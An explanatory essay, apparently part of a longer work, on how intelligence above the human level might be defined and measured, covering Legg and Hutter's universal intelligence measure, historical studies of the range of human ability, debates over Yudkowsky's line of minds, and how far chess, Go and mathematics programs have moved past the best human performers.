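In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways to exceed human intelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective superintelligence* combines many smaller minds so well that together they far outperform any existing group. A *quality superintelligence* thinks at least as fast as a person and much better, as people think much better than chimpanzees do.

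Deutsch accepts that the first kind is possible but rejects the third. Chollet thinks civilisation is already something like the second. But large groups of people cooperate badly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with help from four strong young players. MIRI attributes this to the slow exchange of ideas through speech and writing, which machines could avoid.

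Bostrom also listed advantages that electronic hardware has over neurons. The last row of the table follows from the signal speeds.

| | Brain | Electronic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed of a basic element | about 200 signals a second | about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Signal speed | up to 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second |
| Largest width a signal can cross and return in 10 milliseconds | 60 cm | 1,500 km |

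The limits that birth, food and the skull place on human brains don't apply to computers. A computer can fill a building and draw megawatts of power. Its owner can also copy everything it has learned onto another machine.

The first row makes neurons look worse than they are, because one neuron does much more than one switch on a chip. David Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2021 that imitating a single neuron from the cortex took an artificial neural network with five to eight layers. Billions of neurons also work at the same time. The comparison does show that machines can escape these particular limits of brains. But fast hardware doesn't make a poor program intelligent, so Bostrom's list makes the first two kinds of superintelligence easier to believe in than the third.

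### A definition that doesn't mention people

An IQ compares a person with other people, so it can't say how intelligent a very different mind is. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed an absolute measure. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or situation that a computer could simulate, and it gives the agent rewards for doing well. The score of an agent π is

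Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula adds up the expected rewards from all environments and halves an environment's weight for each additional bit of complexity.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns a reward of 0.8 in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third scores 0.125. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the most complex environment and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. This is why Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else.

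They favour simple environments because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an IQ test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure performance across many environments but rejects this preference for simplicity as a basis for the measure.

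The formula gives fast learners higher scores, because slow learners miss out on early rewards, but it doesn't account for how much computing power an agent uses. Legg and Hutter defend this omission by arguing that if a rat could think as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

### The highest possible score

The weights sum to at most 1, as do the rewards in each environment, so no agent can score above 1. The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. Before each action, it considers every environment that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward.

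This maximum is a ceiling for any mind, but it follows from the definition and doesn't show how close people are to it. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very highly compared with some learning programs, because human brains are specialised for processing input from the human senses. The maximum is also an average across tasks, so other agents can beat AIXI at particular ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start out knowing nothing about roads.

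No physical system can be AIXI. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, a computer would have to work out which shorter programs eventually give the right output and which run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this, however fast the hardware. Even without this obstacle, there would be far too many possible futures to consider. Legg and Veness could therefore only estimate scores in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by testing simple agents on a sample of randomly generated environments.

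A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter call the computer that defines the language the *reference machine*. If an environment takes 100 bits to describe on one machine and 10 on another, its weight differs between the two by a factor of 2⁹⁰. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

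Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can matter. They chose one that gives heavy weight to an environment in which the agent loses all future reward if it departs from some fixed behaviour, such as always doing nothing. An AIXI built on this machine does nothing for as long as it expects some reward for doing so. Because it never tries anything else, it never finds out that the penalty isn't real. Its score on an ordinary reference machine can be close to the minimum. They also showed that any agent a computer can run can score as close to the maximum as they liked if they chose the machine to suit it.

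Predicting a sequence doesn't have this problem, because the next item appears whatever the predictor guessed. A bad starting assumption therefore causes only a limited number of mistakes. An agent that acts, however, sees only the results of its own choices. Leike and Hutter's machines are contrived, and a rule that allowed only very simple reference machines might exclude them. But there is no agreed way to pick the right machine, so two researchers could use the same formula and disagree about which of two minds is more intelligent.

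## How wide the human range is on an absolute scale

People who picture Albert Einstein near the top of a scale of intelligence usually imagine that humans fill almost all of it. We can't use IQ to check this, because it only measures people relative to one another. Researchers would have to measure the *human range*, the distance between low and high human performance, in units that don't depend on rank.

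### Wechsler's ratios

David Wechsler, who later designed the Wechsler IQ tests, made an early attempt to measure this range in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). He collected about ninety sets of measurements, on groups of 200 to nearly 100,000 people. In each set, he compared the 2nd and the 999th person in every thousand by dividing the larger measurement by the smaller. He left out the very lowest and highest so that a freak case or a mistake couldn't decide the result.

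Among 96,239 American soldiers, for example, the 2nd man in each thousand was 152.6 cm tall. The ratio was 1.28, so the 999th must have been about 195 cm. The British psychologist William Stephenson (1936), in a review also titled *The Range of Human Capacities*, picked out these examples among others:

| Measurement | Ratio between the 999th and the 2nd person |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
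| Height | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than we usually believe. He also looked for a mathematical constant behind the ratios. He had once suggested that the largest possible ratio was *e*, about 2.718, but the ratio for the learning test is higher. In the book he reported that many ratios fell near 1.26, 1.59, 2.00 and 2.52, each 1.26 times the one before. Stephenson had doubts about this pattern.

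The ratios describe what people could do when tested, not the most they could ever do. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer explains in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* that Wechsler used "capacity" to mean present ability. Practice and schooling therefore affect the figures for card sorting and learning.

Even for bodies, there is no single true ratio for how much bigger one person is than another, because the ratio depends on what we measure. If two men have the same proportions and one is 1.28 times as tall as the other, the taller man weighs about 2.1 times as much, because weight increases with the cube of height.

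### Why the IQ ratio means nothing

The ratio of two measurements is meaningful only if the scale has a true zero. Wechsler's list includes body temperatures of 36.2 and 37.7 °C, which have a ratio of 1.04. In kelvins, which start at absolute zero, the ratio is 1.005. Zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, which has nothing to do with how much heat a body contains.

The zero on the IQ scale is just as arbitrary. On a modern test, the second-lowest and second-highest scorers in a thousand people get about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. If test makers had set the average at 200 and kept the same standard deviation, they would score 157 and 243, and the ratio would be 1.5. With an average of 50, they would score 7 and 93, and the ratio would be 13.

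In 1935 an IQ was still a ratio of mental age to actual age, which may have made dividing one IQ by another look more reasonable. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 138 performed like a typical child of 13.8, and one with an IQ of 60 like a typical six-year-old, so the abler child performed like someone 2.3 times as old. But nobody thinks a fourteen-year-old has exactly 2.3 times the intelligence of a six-year-old.

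In 1928, Thurstone tried to find a true zero for intelligence. He used his method of absolute scaling to put children of different ages on a common scale, and noticed that scores spread out as the average rose. He reasoned that a group with no ability could have no differences in ability, so he extended the trend back to the point where the spread would vanish. Suppose the average rises from 3 units to 7 between two ages, and the SD from 1 unit to 2. The SD would then reach zero at an average of −1. Measured from there, the averages are 4 and 8, so the older children would have twice the ability of the younger ones.

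Thurstone's zero fell around the time of birth, which is at least plausible. But the method works only if the trend stays straight at ages nobody had tested and the units on his scale are equal.

The exponentiated version of the Rasch scale also has a zero, meaning no chance of answering any question correctly. If ability on the ordinary θ scale has an SD of one unit, the 999th person has more than 300 times the exponentiated ability of the 2nd. That ratio is no more trustworthy than Wechsler's 2.3, because we could square every ability and difficulty, adjust the formula to match, and get about 100,000 from the same answers.

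### Stephenson's reply

Stephenson thought that Wechsler would have found much larger ratios if he had looked further. University College London gave an intelligence test to about 400 applicants each year. The 2nd and 999th people in a thousand scored 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. We would expect university applicants to differ less than the general population.

Stephenson wrote that "all depends on what one takes to be 'units of amount'". The London test allowed only a short time for each question, so slow candidates rarely finished one, while quick candidates got through 400 or more in two hours. He argued that a longer test with more questions would increase the difference, and that testing a wider range of people could raise the ratio into the hundreds.

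He was right that the ratio depends on the test, though making the test longer wouldn't necessarily change it. If both candidates kept up their pace for four hours, they would score 100 and 800, still a ratio of 8. Changing the difficulty of the questions would have a much larger effect. Adding 100 questions that everybody could answer would make the scores 150 and 500, a ratio of 3.3. Removing 45 questions that everybody got right would instead make them 5 and 355, a ratio of 71.

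Stephenson accepted the small ratios for physical measurements but expected much larger ones for mental abilities. He still agreed with Wechsler that people exaggerate the distance between themselves and a genius, and he thought many people could have had the simple ideas of Newton or Einstein. His own examination scores neither support nor undermine that belief, because an examiner could have made the ratio between scores almost anything.

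### Counting digits

Memory tests seem to offer a better unit. Jacobs introduced one in 1887, according to Young's *A Comparative Study of Audito-Vocal Digit Spans*, and Binet included it in his scale. The examiner reads out a series of digits once and the person repeats it. *The Diagnostic Value of the Audito-Vocal Digit Memory Span* defines the forward span as the longest series a person can repeat exactly, and the reverse span as the longest they can repeat backwards. Both spans have a true zero, and their unit, one digit, is the same at every level of ability.

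*A Study of Test Results at the Third and Fifth Grade Levels* reports reverse spans of 2 to 6 digits in a group of fifth-graders born within six months of one another. This threefold range fits Wechsler's picture well. But there are 100 possible series of two digits and a million of six, so the range is ten thousandfold if we instead count the possibilities that a child can tell apart.

Digit span also depends heavily on method. In 1980 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and his colleagues reported that a student had raised his span from 7 digits to 79 in about 230 hours of practice. That elevenfold range is several times as wide as the range among the fifth-graders. The student, a keen runner, remembered groups of digits as race times, and his span for letters hardly changed.

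### Shockley's eight factors

Differences become much larger when researchers count what people produce. One paper on scientific output is by William Shockley, a physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious for promoting eugenics. The ecologist Brian McGill, in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, sees the roots of those views in Shockley's paper, but its statistical argument doesn't depend on them.

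In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, Shockley (1957) found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. He pointed out that people differ far less in how fast they can run a mile or talk. The publication rates had a long upper tail and were approximately log-normal, meaning that their logarithms roughly followed a normal curve.

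His explanation was that a scientist has to succeed at several things to publish a paper. Raj Laboratory's *The Shockley model of academic performance* (2014) lists eight. She has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write well enough, learn from criticism, make herself submit the paper, and persist with the changes that the journal wants. If she is hopeless at any one of these, being good at the other seven won't help much. Shockley therefore multiplied the factors instead of adding them:

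output = F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × … × F₈

Stanford's *How to publish* notes that a scientist who is 50% better than a colleague in all eight factors on the list will produce 1.5⁸, or about 25, times as many papers. If the factors added instead of multiplying, she would produce only 50% more. Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms, so the distribution of output is roughly log-normal.

We can use this to check whether Wechsler's small ratios are compatible with Shockley's large one. Suppose each factor is log-normal and varies as much as card sorting, with a ratio of 2.5 between the 999th and the 2nd person. If the eight factors are independent, their product has a spread on a logarithmic scale √8 (about 2.8) times that of each factor. The ratio for output is then 2.5 to the power of 2.8, or about 13.

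People who are good at one of these things are probably somewhat better at the others too. If the factors correlate at 0.3, about the average for mental tests, the ratio rises to about 96. A correlation of just under 0.2 gives Shockley's ratio of fifty. The comparison is rough, because Shockley wasn't comparing the 2nd and 999th scientist in a thousand. But it shows that output can vary fiftyfold even if nobody is fifty times better at any one factor.

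A small difference in ability can also become a large difference in output when a task has many steps. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and one mathematician gets each step right 90% of the time and another 80%. The first will complete the whole proof correctly 12% of the time and the second 1.2%, a tenfold difference. Competition can widen the gap further. If two laboratories always look for the same results, and one needs nine months where the other needs ten, the faster laboratory will make every discovery.

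Early success can also lead to more success, because a scientist with a few good papers finds it easier to get grants, students and the next job. Some of the fiftyfold range may therefore come from differences in circumstances. We can't work out how much from the log-normal shape, since multiplying any handful of factors would produce a similar shape, whether they were talents or grants.

A count of papers is also a poor measure of achievement. *The Science of Science* (Wang and Barabási, 2021) lists 248 papers for Einstein and 330 for Sigmund Freud. Peter Higgs, who predicted the Higgs boson, had published 25 by the age of 84. Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, published only seven, which makes Einstein 35 times as productive by Shockley's measure.

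### Is job performance a bell curve?

Psychologists who study work have had a similar argument. In 2012 Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis published an analysis of 198 samples with more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They measured performance by results such as publications, award nominations and election wins, and concluded that it usually follows a power law instead of a normal curve.

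Under a power law, each doubling of output makes the people who reach it rarer by the same factor. If that factor is four and one person in 100 produces at least 10 units, then one in 10,000 produces at least 100 and one in a million at least 1,000. Extreme performers would be expected under such a distribution, and they would produce a large share of the total output.

James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in 2014 that the choice of measures could explain much of this. Counting rare successes produces a lopsided distribution even when people are equally good. If everybody has the same ability and wins prizes purely by chance, with an average of half a prize per person, 61% of people will win nothing and the luckiest 9% will win 39% of the prizes.

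Studying only elite performers has a similar effect. Among people with IQs above 130 on a perfectly normal curve, 57% score below 135 and 6% score above 145. A researcher who studied only this group would find most scores clustered near the bottom, with a long upper tail. Beck and colleagues argued that performance looks much closer to normal when researchers include the full range of workers and measure what they do across many tasks.

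They had a good case against treating the power law as a fact about ability. But employers and readers of science often care about the rare successes, which O'Boyle and Aguinis were measuring. How well people do their daily work can follow a normal curve even when their results follow a lopsided one.

The power law may also be the wrong curve for the results. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on Shockley's model, notes that researchers who find a power law don't always check whether a log-normal curve would fit better. The two curves differ mainly at the far end, where there are few cases. Aguinis later worked with Joo and Bradley on a more careful comparison, *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, which tested several kinds of curve and found that most of their samples had an exponential tail. Output with such a tail is lopsided, but its extremes are milder than under a pure power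 law.

Luck matters most in the most dramatic figures. In *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours discusses the claim that the top 1% of startup founders get 80% of the equity value. It concludes that such differences are important but often oversold, and asks how much of them anyone could have predicted. A founder's wealth reflects luck as well as ability, so it overstates how far she stood above the others when she began.

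### Yudkowsky's line of minds

All of these measurements compare people with people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks this is why the human range looks so wide. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay first posted in 2008 and available on Read the Sequences, he described the everyday scale of intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He proposed a longer line that starts with a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot with Einstein right beside him, and continues far past Einstein with no people on it.

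His main reason was that the two men have almost identical brains. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein had at most some minor genetic improvements. The village idiot's brain differs much more from a chimpanzee's than from Einstein's, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart.

Yudkowsky also thought that even Einstein used his brain very inefficiently. People need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He calculated that if an important insight takes at most five minutes, someone awake for 16 hours a day could in theory have 5,760 a month.

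When Yudkowsky showed this line at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". This astonished Yudkowsky, who had grown up on science fiction about planet-sized brains and put those on the right, though he admitted that imaginary beings are not evidence.

The list of brain parts is a weaker argument than it looks, because chimpanzees also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A comparison based on parts alone would put the chimpanzee beside the two men. Yudkowsky needs a measure of how much the parts differ, and he doesn't provide one. The calculation about insights leaves out the time people spend looking for them, which is presumably where a more intelligent mind would have the advantage.

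But the picture is partly right. Millions of years of natural selection separate people from chimpanzees, whereas two people with the same parents can be very different. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.4, two siblings differ by about 13 points on average.

### The broken machine

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that people vary enormously at actual tasks, however similar their brains are. On most tasks, human performance extends down to complete failure. AI Impacts therefore disputes the argument by Yudkowsky's supporters that, because the village idiot and Einstein have such similar brains, an AI that reached the village idiot's level would pass Einstein's almost at once. Board-game programs took decades to get from weak human play to the best.

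Its examples include Shockley's laboratories and the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students. One year, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. Running is another example. The best runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies have nearly the same design.

Some of this evidence has the weakness that Stephenson identified. The Putnam's ratio is infinite only because its questions are too hard for most entrants, who are already good at mathematics. An easier contest would have made the same students look much closer together. AI Impacts concedes that large differences in performance may not be typical, and that learning and narrow skills may cause many of them.

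The more important reply concerns how hard it would be to build a better mind. Katja Grace of AI Impacts asks us to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow ones have something broken, such as a fuel tank, that could be fixed in an afternoon. An engineer building her own car would be wrong to expect it to race soon after it can crawl, because it still lacks nearly everything that makes a rocket car fast.

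If people differ mostly because of harmful mutations, someone with a low IQ has the same excellent design as Einstein, with more parts slightly out of order. Grace also points out that the brain of someone who has just died closely resembles a living one, yet a machine that can do everything a dead person can is not close to matching a living person.

A reader of Grace's essay asked whether computers might improve quickly without a change in design, as a broken car does when it is repaired. Grace answered that the best AI at any time is by definition the best anyone has built, and that it would be strange for researchers to have an excellent design but only broken copies of it. Her answer is less convincing now than it was in 2015, because developers have since made neural networks far more capable by giving similar designs more data and computing power. A design can therefore have much unused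 potential without being broken.

AI Impacts deliberately leaves open how far intelligence could extend above the human level. We can't infer how much room there is above Einstein from a wide range below him.

### Alexander's zoological IQ

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's line convincing, and later Grace's evidence too. He tried to reconcile them in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He thought harmful mutations could explain why people differ but didn't resolve the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

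Alexander considered whether people vary widely at chess because their brains evolved for other purposes. Catching a ball takes very fast calculation, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He compared this to a child whose expensive gaming computer will only run Minecraft, so when she needs a calculator, she builds a very slow one out of Minecraft blocks. Brains may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and good players may have found a way to use more of their brains' computing power. But he noticed that people also vary widely at driving, which depends on the sort of seeing and moving that brains should be good at.

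He was more attracted to the idea that the human range is immense. He imagined a zoological IQ on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Every human is far above the chimpanzee, but most of the scale lies within the human range. He invented these numbers to show that the idea is coherent, and they aren't evidence for it.

When Alexander looked for actual figures, which gap between species was larger depended on whether he compared them by ratio or by subtraction. The *encephalization quotient*, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The chimpanzee figure is five times the mouse figure, while the human figure is only three times the chimpanzee figure, so the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger by ratio. By subtraction, the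 gap between chimpanzee and human is larger, at 5 compared with 2.

Alexander also compared brain volumes. In a sample of 46 men, these ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. The men's range of 450 is not much less than the gap of 550 between the smallest-brained man and the largest-brained chimpanzee. He called brain volume a very weak proxy for intelligence, and its weak correlation with IQ among living people is a good reason to ignore the comparison.

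A task that both animals and people can learn would be more informative. In an experiment from the 1960s, subjects had to learn to pick the odd one out of several objects. Monkeys needed about 1,470 attempts, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human group 138. The children were closer to the chimpanzees than to the best human group, in both difference and ratio. But this is a single old experiment, and the gap between the human groups may owe more to age and language than to the differences that IQ measures.

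Alexander pointed out that an immense human range would only partly reassure people who worry about fast progress in AI. Machines might take a long time to cross it, but evolution would have produced it in a short time, which would suggest that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists.

### Three different distances

Much of the disagreement comes from using one scale to measure three different things. *Design similarity* is how alike two brains are in structure. *Task performance* is how well each brain does a given task. *Development effort* is how much work it would take to build a mind that performs at a given level.

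Two computer programs can be almost identical in design and still perform very differently. Suppose a programmer spends ten years on a program that designs bridges, then mistypes one character so that it crashes whenever she starts it. She might repair it in ten minutes, but somebody starting from nothing would need ten years to write the working version.

| Distance | Human range compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees |
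|---|---|
| Design similarity | Very small |
| Task performance | Small on some tasks and very large on others |
| Development effort | Unknown |

Yudkowsky places the village idiot beside Einstein because their brains are similar. Hofstadter was probably thinking of Einstein's achievements, in which case both men could have been right. Alexander is mostly asking about performance. He lists the amount of evolution, the number of neurons and the results on various tasks as if they all supported Yudkowsky's line, but the human range is wide on many tasks.

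They still disagree about whether similarity of design is evidence about development effort, and better definitions wouldn't settle that. Grace's rocket cars show that it need not be, because a small difference between two finished machines can be trivial to repair, and knowing how to repair it is no guide to building either one. Someone on Yudkowsky's side could answer that not all differences between people are faults. If some of Einstein's advantage came from a small change that made an ordinary brain work better, an engineer who had already built the ordinary brain might find that change quickly. Geneticists have found that the variants associated with high intelligence are mostly the same ones that affect intelligence in everyone else, but they don't yet know what most of those variants do in the brain, so they can't say which are repairs and which are improvements.

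## What machines have shown about the top of the human range

Chess and Go programs kept improving well after they caught up with the best human players, which suggests that the best human minds are not close to a limit for any mind. But programmers needed decades to get from a beginner's level of play to a champion's, which would be surprising if the weakest and strongest people had nearly the same ability.

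### From beginner to champion

Chess has the best records, because players use a common scale. A player's *Elo rating* depends on her results against other rated players. If her rating is *d* points above her opponent's, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, then

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 Elo points above her opponent scores 76% of the available game points on average, and one rated 400 above scores 91%. This is the Rasch model in different units, with an opponent in place of a question and about 174 Elo points to one unit of θ. As with θ, people can dispute whether Elo's units are equal. But an Elo rating depends on whom a player can beat, not on how rare her ability is, so it suits machines better than an IQ does.

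A beginner at chess has a rating of about 800, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. AI Impacts first estimated that programs took about forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800. Its later *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 49 years for the climb from beginner level to above the best human rating. The first complete chess program, from around 1957, supposedly played at about 800, but that figure comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, above any human rating before or since. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one short match didn't prove that it was the stronger player.

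AI Impacts first estimated that Go programs took about 25 years to cross most of the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) put the time to cross the full range at more than 30 years. The starting date is partly guesswork, because early Go programs rarely played in tournaments, so they had no ratings. The end date is firmer, because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 of 100 games.

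| Task | Starting level | Level reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | respectable amateur, 1952 | beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | about 40 years |
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above every human rating, 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | best human, 2017 | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | beginner, 1998 | top professional or better, 2018 | about 20 years |
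| Naming objects in photographs | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |

The last two rows are less reliable than the others. Korzekwa (2020) counts the StarCraft program of 2018 as superhuman, while a summary from AI Impacts (2020) says only that it reached a high professional level. The photograph test covers a much narrower range, from untrained to trained people.

These times depend on computers and programming methods as well as on how widely people differ. A reader of Slate Star Codex pointed out that early chess programs mostly tried every line of play to a certain depth. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further could take 35 times as much computing power, which takes about ten years to reach if computing power doubles every two years. Programmers found ways to skip bad moves, but skill still rose far more slowly than computing power.

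Go programs improved much faster once they learned which moves to ignore. In 1997 the best program could beat an 11-year-old only if it started with 11 extra stones on the board. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a handicap. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

Machines have improved even faster at mathematics. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI found that GPT-3, a large language model, solved only about a third of a set of primary-school word problems, even after extra training on such problems. Five years later, companies were reporting perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils. Machines took decades to cross the human range in chess, but they won't necessarily take that long in other fields.

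### How far above people the best programs are

Chess programs didn't slow down when they reached the human maximum of 2882 Elo. They gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006. The top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list then rose from 2902 to 3558 by July 2020, about 47 points a year. The 1957 figure is uncertain, and faster hardware contributed to the gains throughout, but the ratings show no sign of a barrier near the human maximum.

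Chess programs are still improving. The developers of Stockfish, the strongest program in most championships, announced that version 19 gains up to 44 points over version 18. Pohl (2026), who runs long matches between programs on two identical laptops, measured a gain of 30 points.

It is harder to say how far above people these programs are. Pohl rates Stockfish 19 at 3905. Carlsen led the December 2026 world rankings with 2804 and was the only player above 2800, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). With a gap of 1,100 points, Carlsen would be expected to get about one draw in 280 games.

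But we can't simply subtract one rating from the other, because Elo ratings are comparable only between players linked by games, and the best programs now play almost entirely against each other. Pohl chose the number 3905 himself, and warns that no realistic human ratings exist for programs this strong. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one variant of chess and 3829 in another.

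Handicap games give a more direct measure. Leela Chess Zero, another program, has a version trained to play without one of its pieces. The developers' *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match in which it started each game without a knight and beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. An older program, Komodo Dragon, had scored only a third of the points in three such matches against grandmasters.

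The size of the advantage depends heavily on how long people have to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes games in which the program gave up a rook, a still larger handicap. It performed like a player rated 2909 when each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move, but like one rated 2321, which many human players could beat, when each side had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. A forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, records that Benjamin, a grandmaster, won a slow match in which the program played without a knight. The program scored evenly against him without its king's knight but struggled without its queen's knight.

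In Go, the gap looks small. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, played KataGo, the strongest Go program, with a two-stone head start. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts the value of that head start at about 18 points. Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Some analysts had thought that a person might need six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

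Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 7 dan, a span of 36 steps. Each step is worth roughly one handicap stone, so a gap of two or three stones is small compared with the differences between people. Three games are a small sample, though, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. He had studied the program for months and noticed that it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. A program trained for handicap games, like Leela, might have done better.

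The match also showed that the top of the human range can rise. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a top-ranked professional, thought even three stones would have been difficult if people hadn't spent ten years learning from programs. In the second game, Shin followed more than 50 moves of a sequence that programs had introduced. AI Impacts suspects that Carlsen's record rating is also partly due to what players learn from machines. Human brains can't have changed much in ten years, so the best play before AlphaGo wasn't the best human brains could do.

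Games have a ceiling, since nobody can do better than perfect play. Researchers solved draughts in 2007 and showed that it is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Chess programs may be approaching that ceiling. Pohl starts his games from positions that favour White, to avoid too many draws. Even so, 63% of Stockfish 19's 39,000 games were drawn, and Black won only 41 games. If these programs are close to perfect play, the rules of chess will eventually stop their progress, at a level well above Carlsen's.

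### A program that beats the champion and loses to a novice

Rating players with a single number means assuming that they differ in one underlying strength, so anyone who beats a strong player should easily beat a weak one. *Champion Model Is No Go* reports an exception, a program trained to exploit KataGo's mistakes. The program won 54% of its games against a version of KataGo that ranked among the world's top 20 players, but it lost to a person who had never played Go before joining the project. That person couldn't beat KataGo by copying the program's strategy.

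One program beat KataGo, a novice beat that program, and KataGo would beat the novice, so no set of ratings can put the three in order. In 2023 a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, used a related weakness to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. Both results show that a program can play better than the best human in ordinary games and still make mistakes that a careful beginner would avoid.

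### When machines get full marks

The hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is Tier 4, which consists of research-level problems. The best program scored about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The program then solved the one remaining problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

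The two scores come from different sets of problems. The original Tier 4 had 50, and a corrected version from June 2026 has 43. Epoch fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and those errors may have caused some of the early failures. But even if correct answers to 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been marked wrong, the true score in July 2025 would have been at most 47%, so the corrections can't explain the whole rise.

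Most people couldn't solve a single Tier 4 problem, so a score of 5% was already beyond nearly everyone. The programs' rise over those fourteen months therefore took place within the upper tail of mathematical ability, where there should be the least room for improvement if the argument for a ceiling is right.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants have nine hours over two days to solve six problems, each worth seven points. Programs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six in 2025. In 2026, companies reported perfect scores of 42 for their programs. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42.

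A score of 42 is the test's ceiling, so someone who could only just solve the six problems gets the same score as someone who could have solved a hundred harder ones. If its chances on different problems were independent, a program with a 90% chance of solving each one would get all six right 53% of the time. A program with a 99% chance would do so 94% of the time. A single perfect paper is therefore weak evidence of which program wrote it, though the first fails ten times as often on each problem. The result shows that the programs have reached the level of the best contestants, who are still at school, but not how far they have gone past it.

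FrontierMath has the same problem now that a program can solve everything in it. To measure anything higher, researchers need tasks without a maximum mark, such as matches between programs, or problems that no person has solved. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a previously unknown way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the German mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

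### Where people still do better

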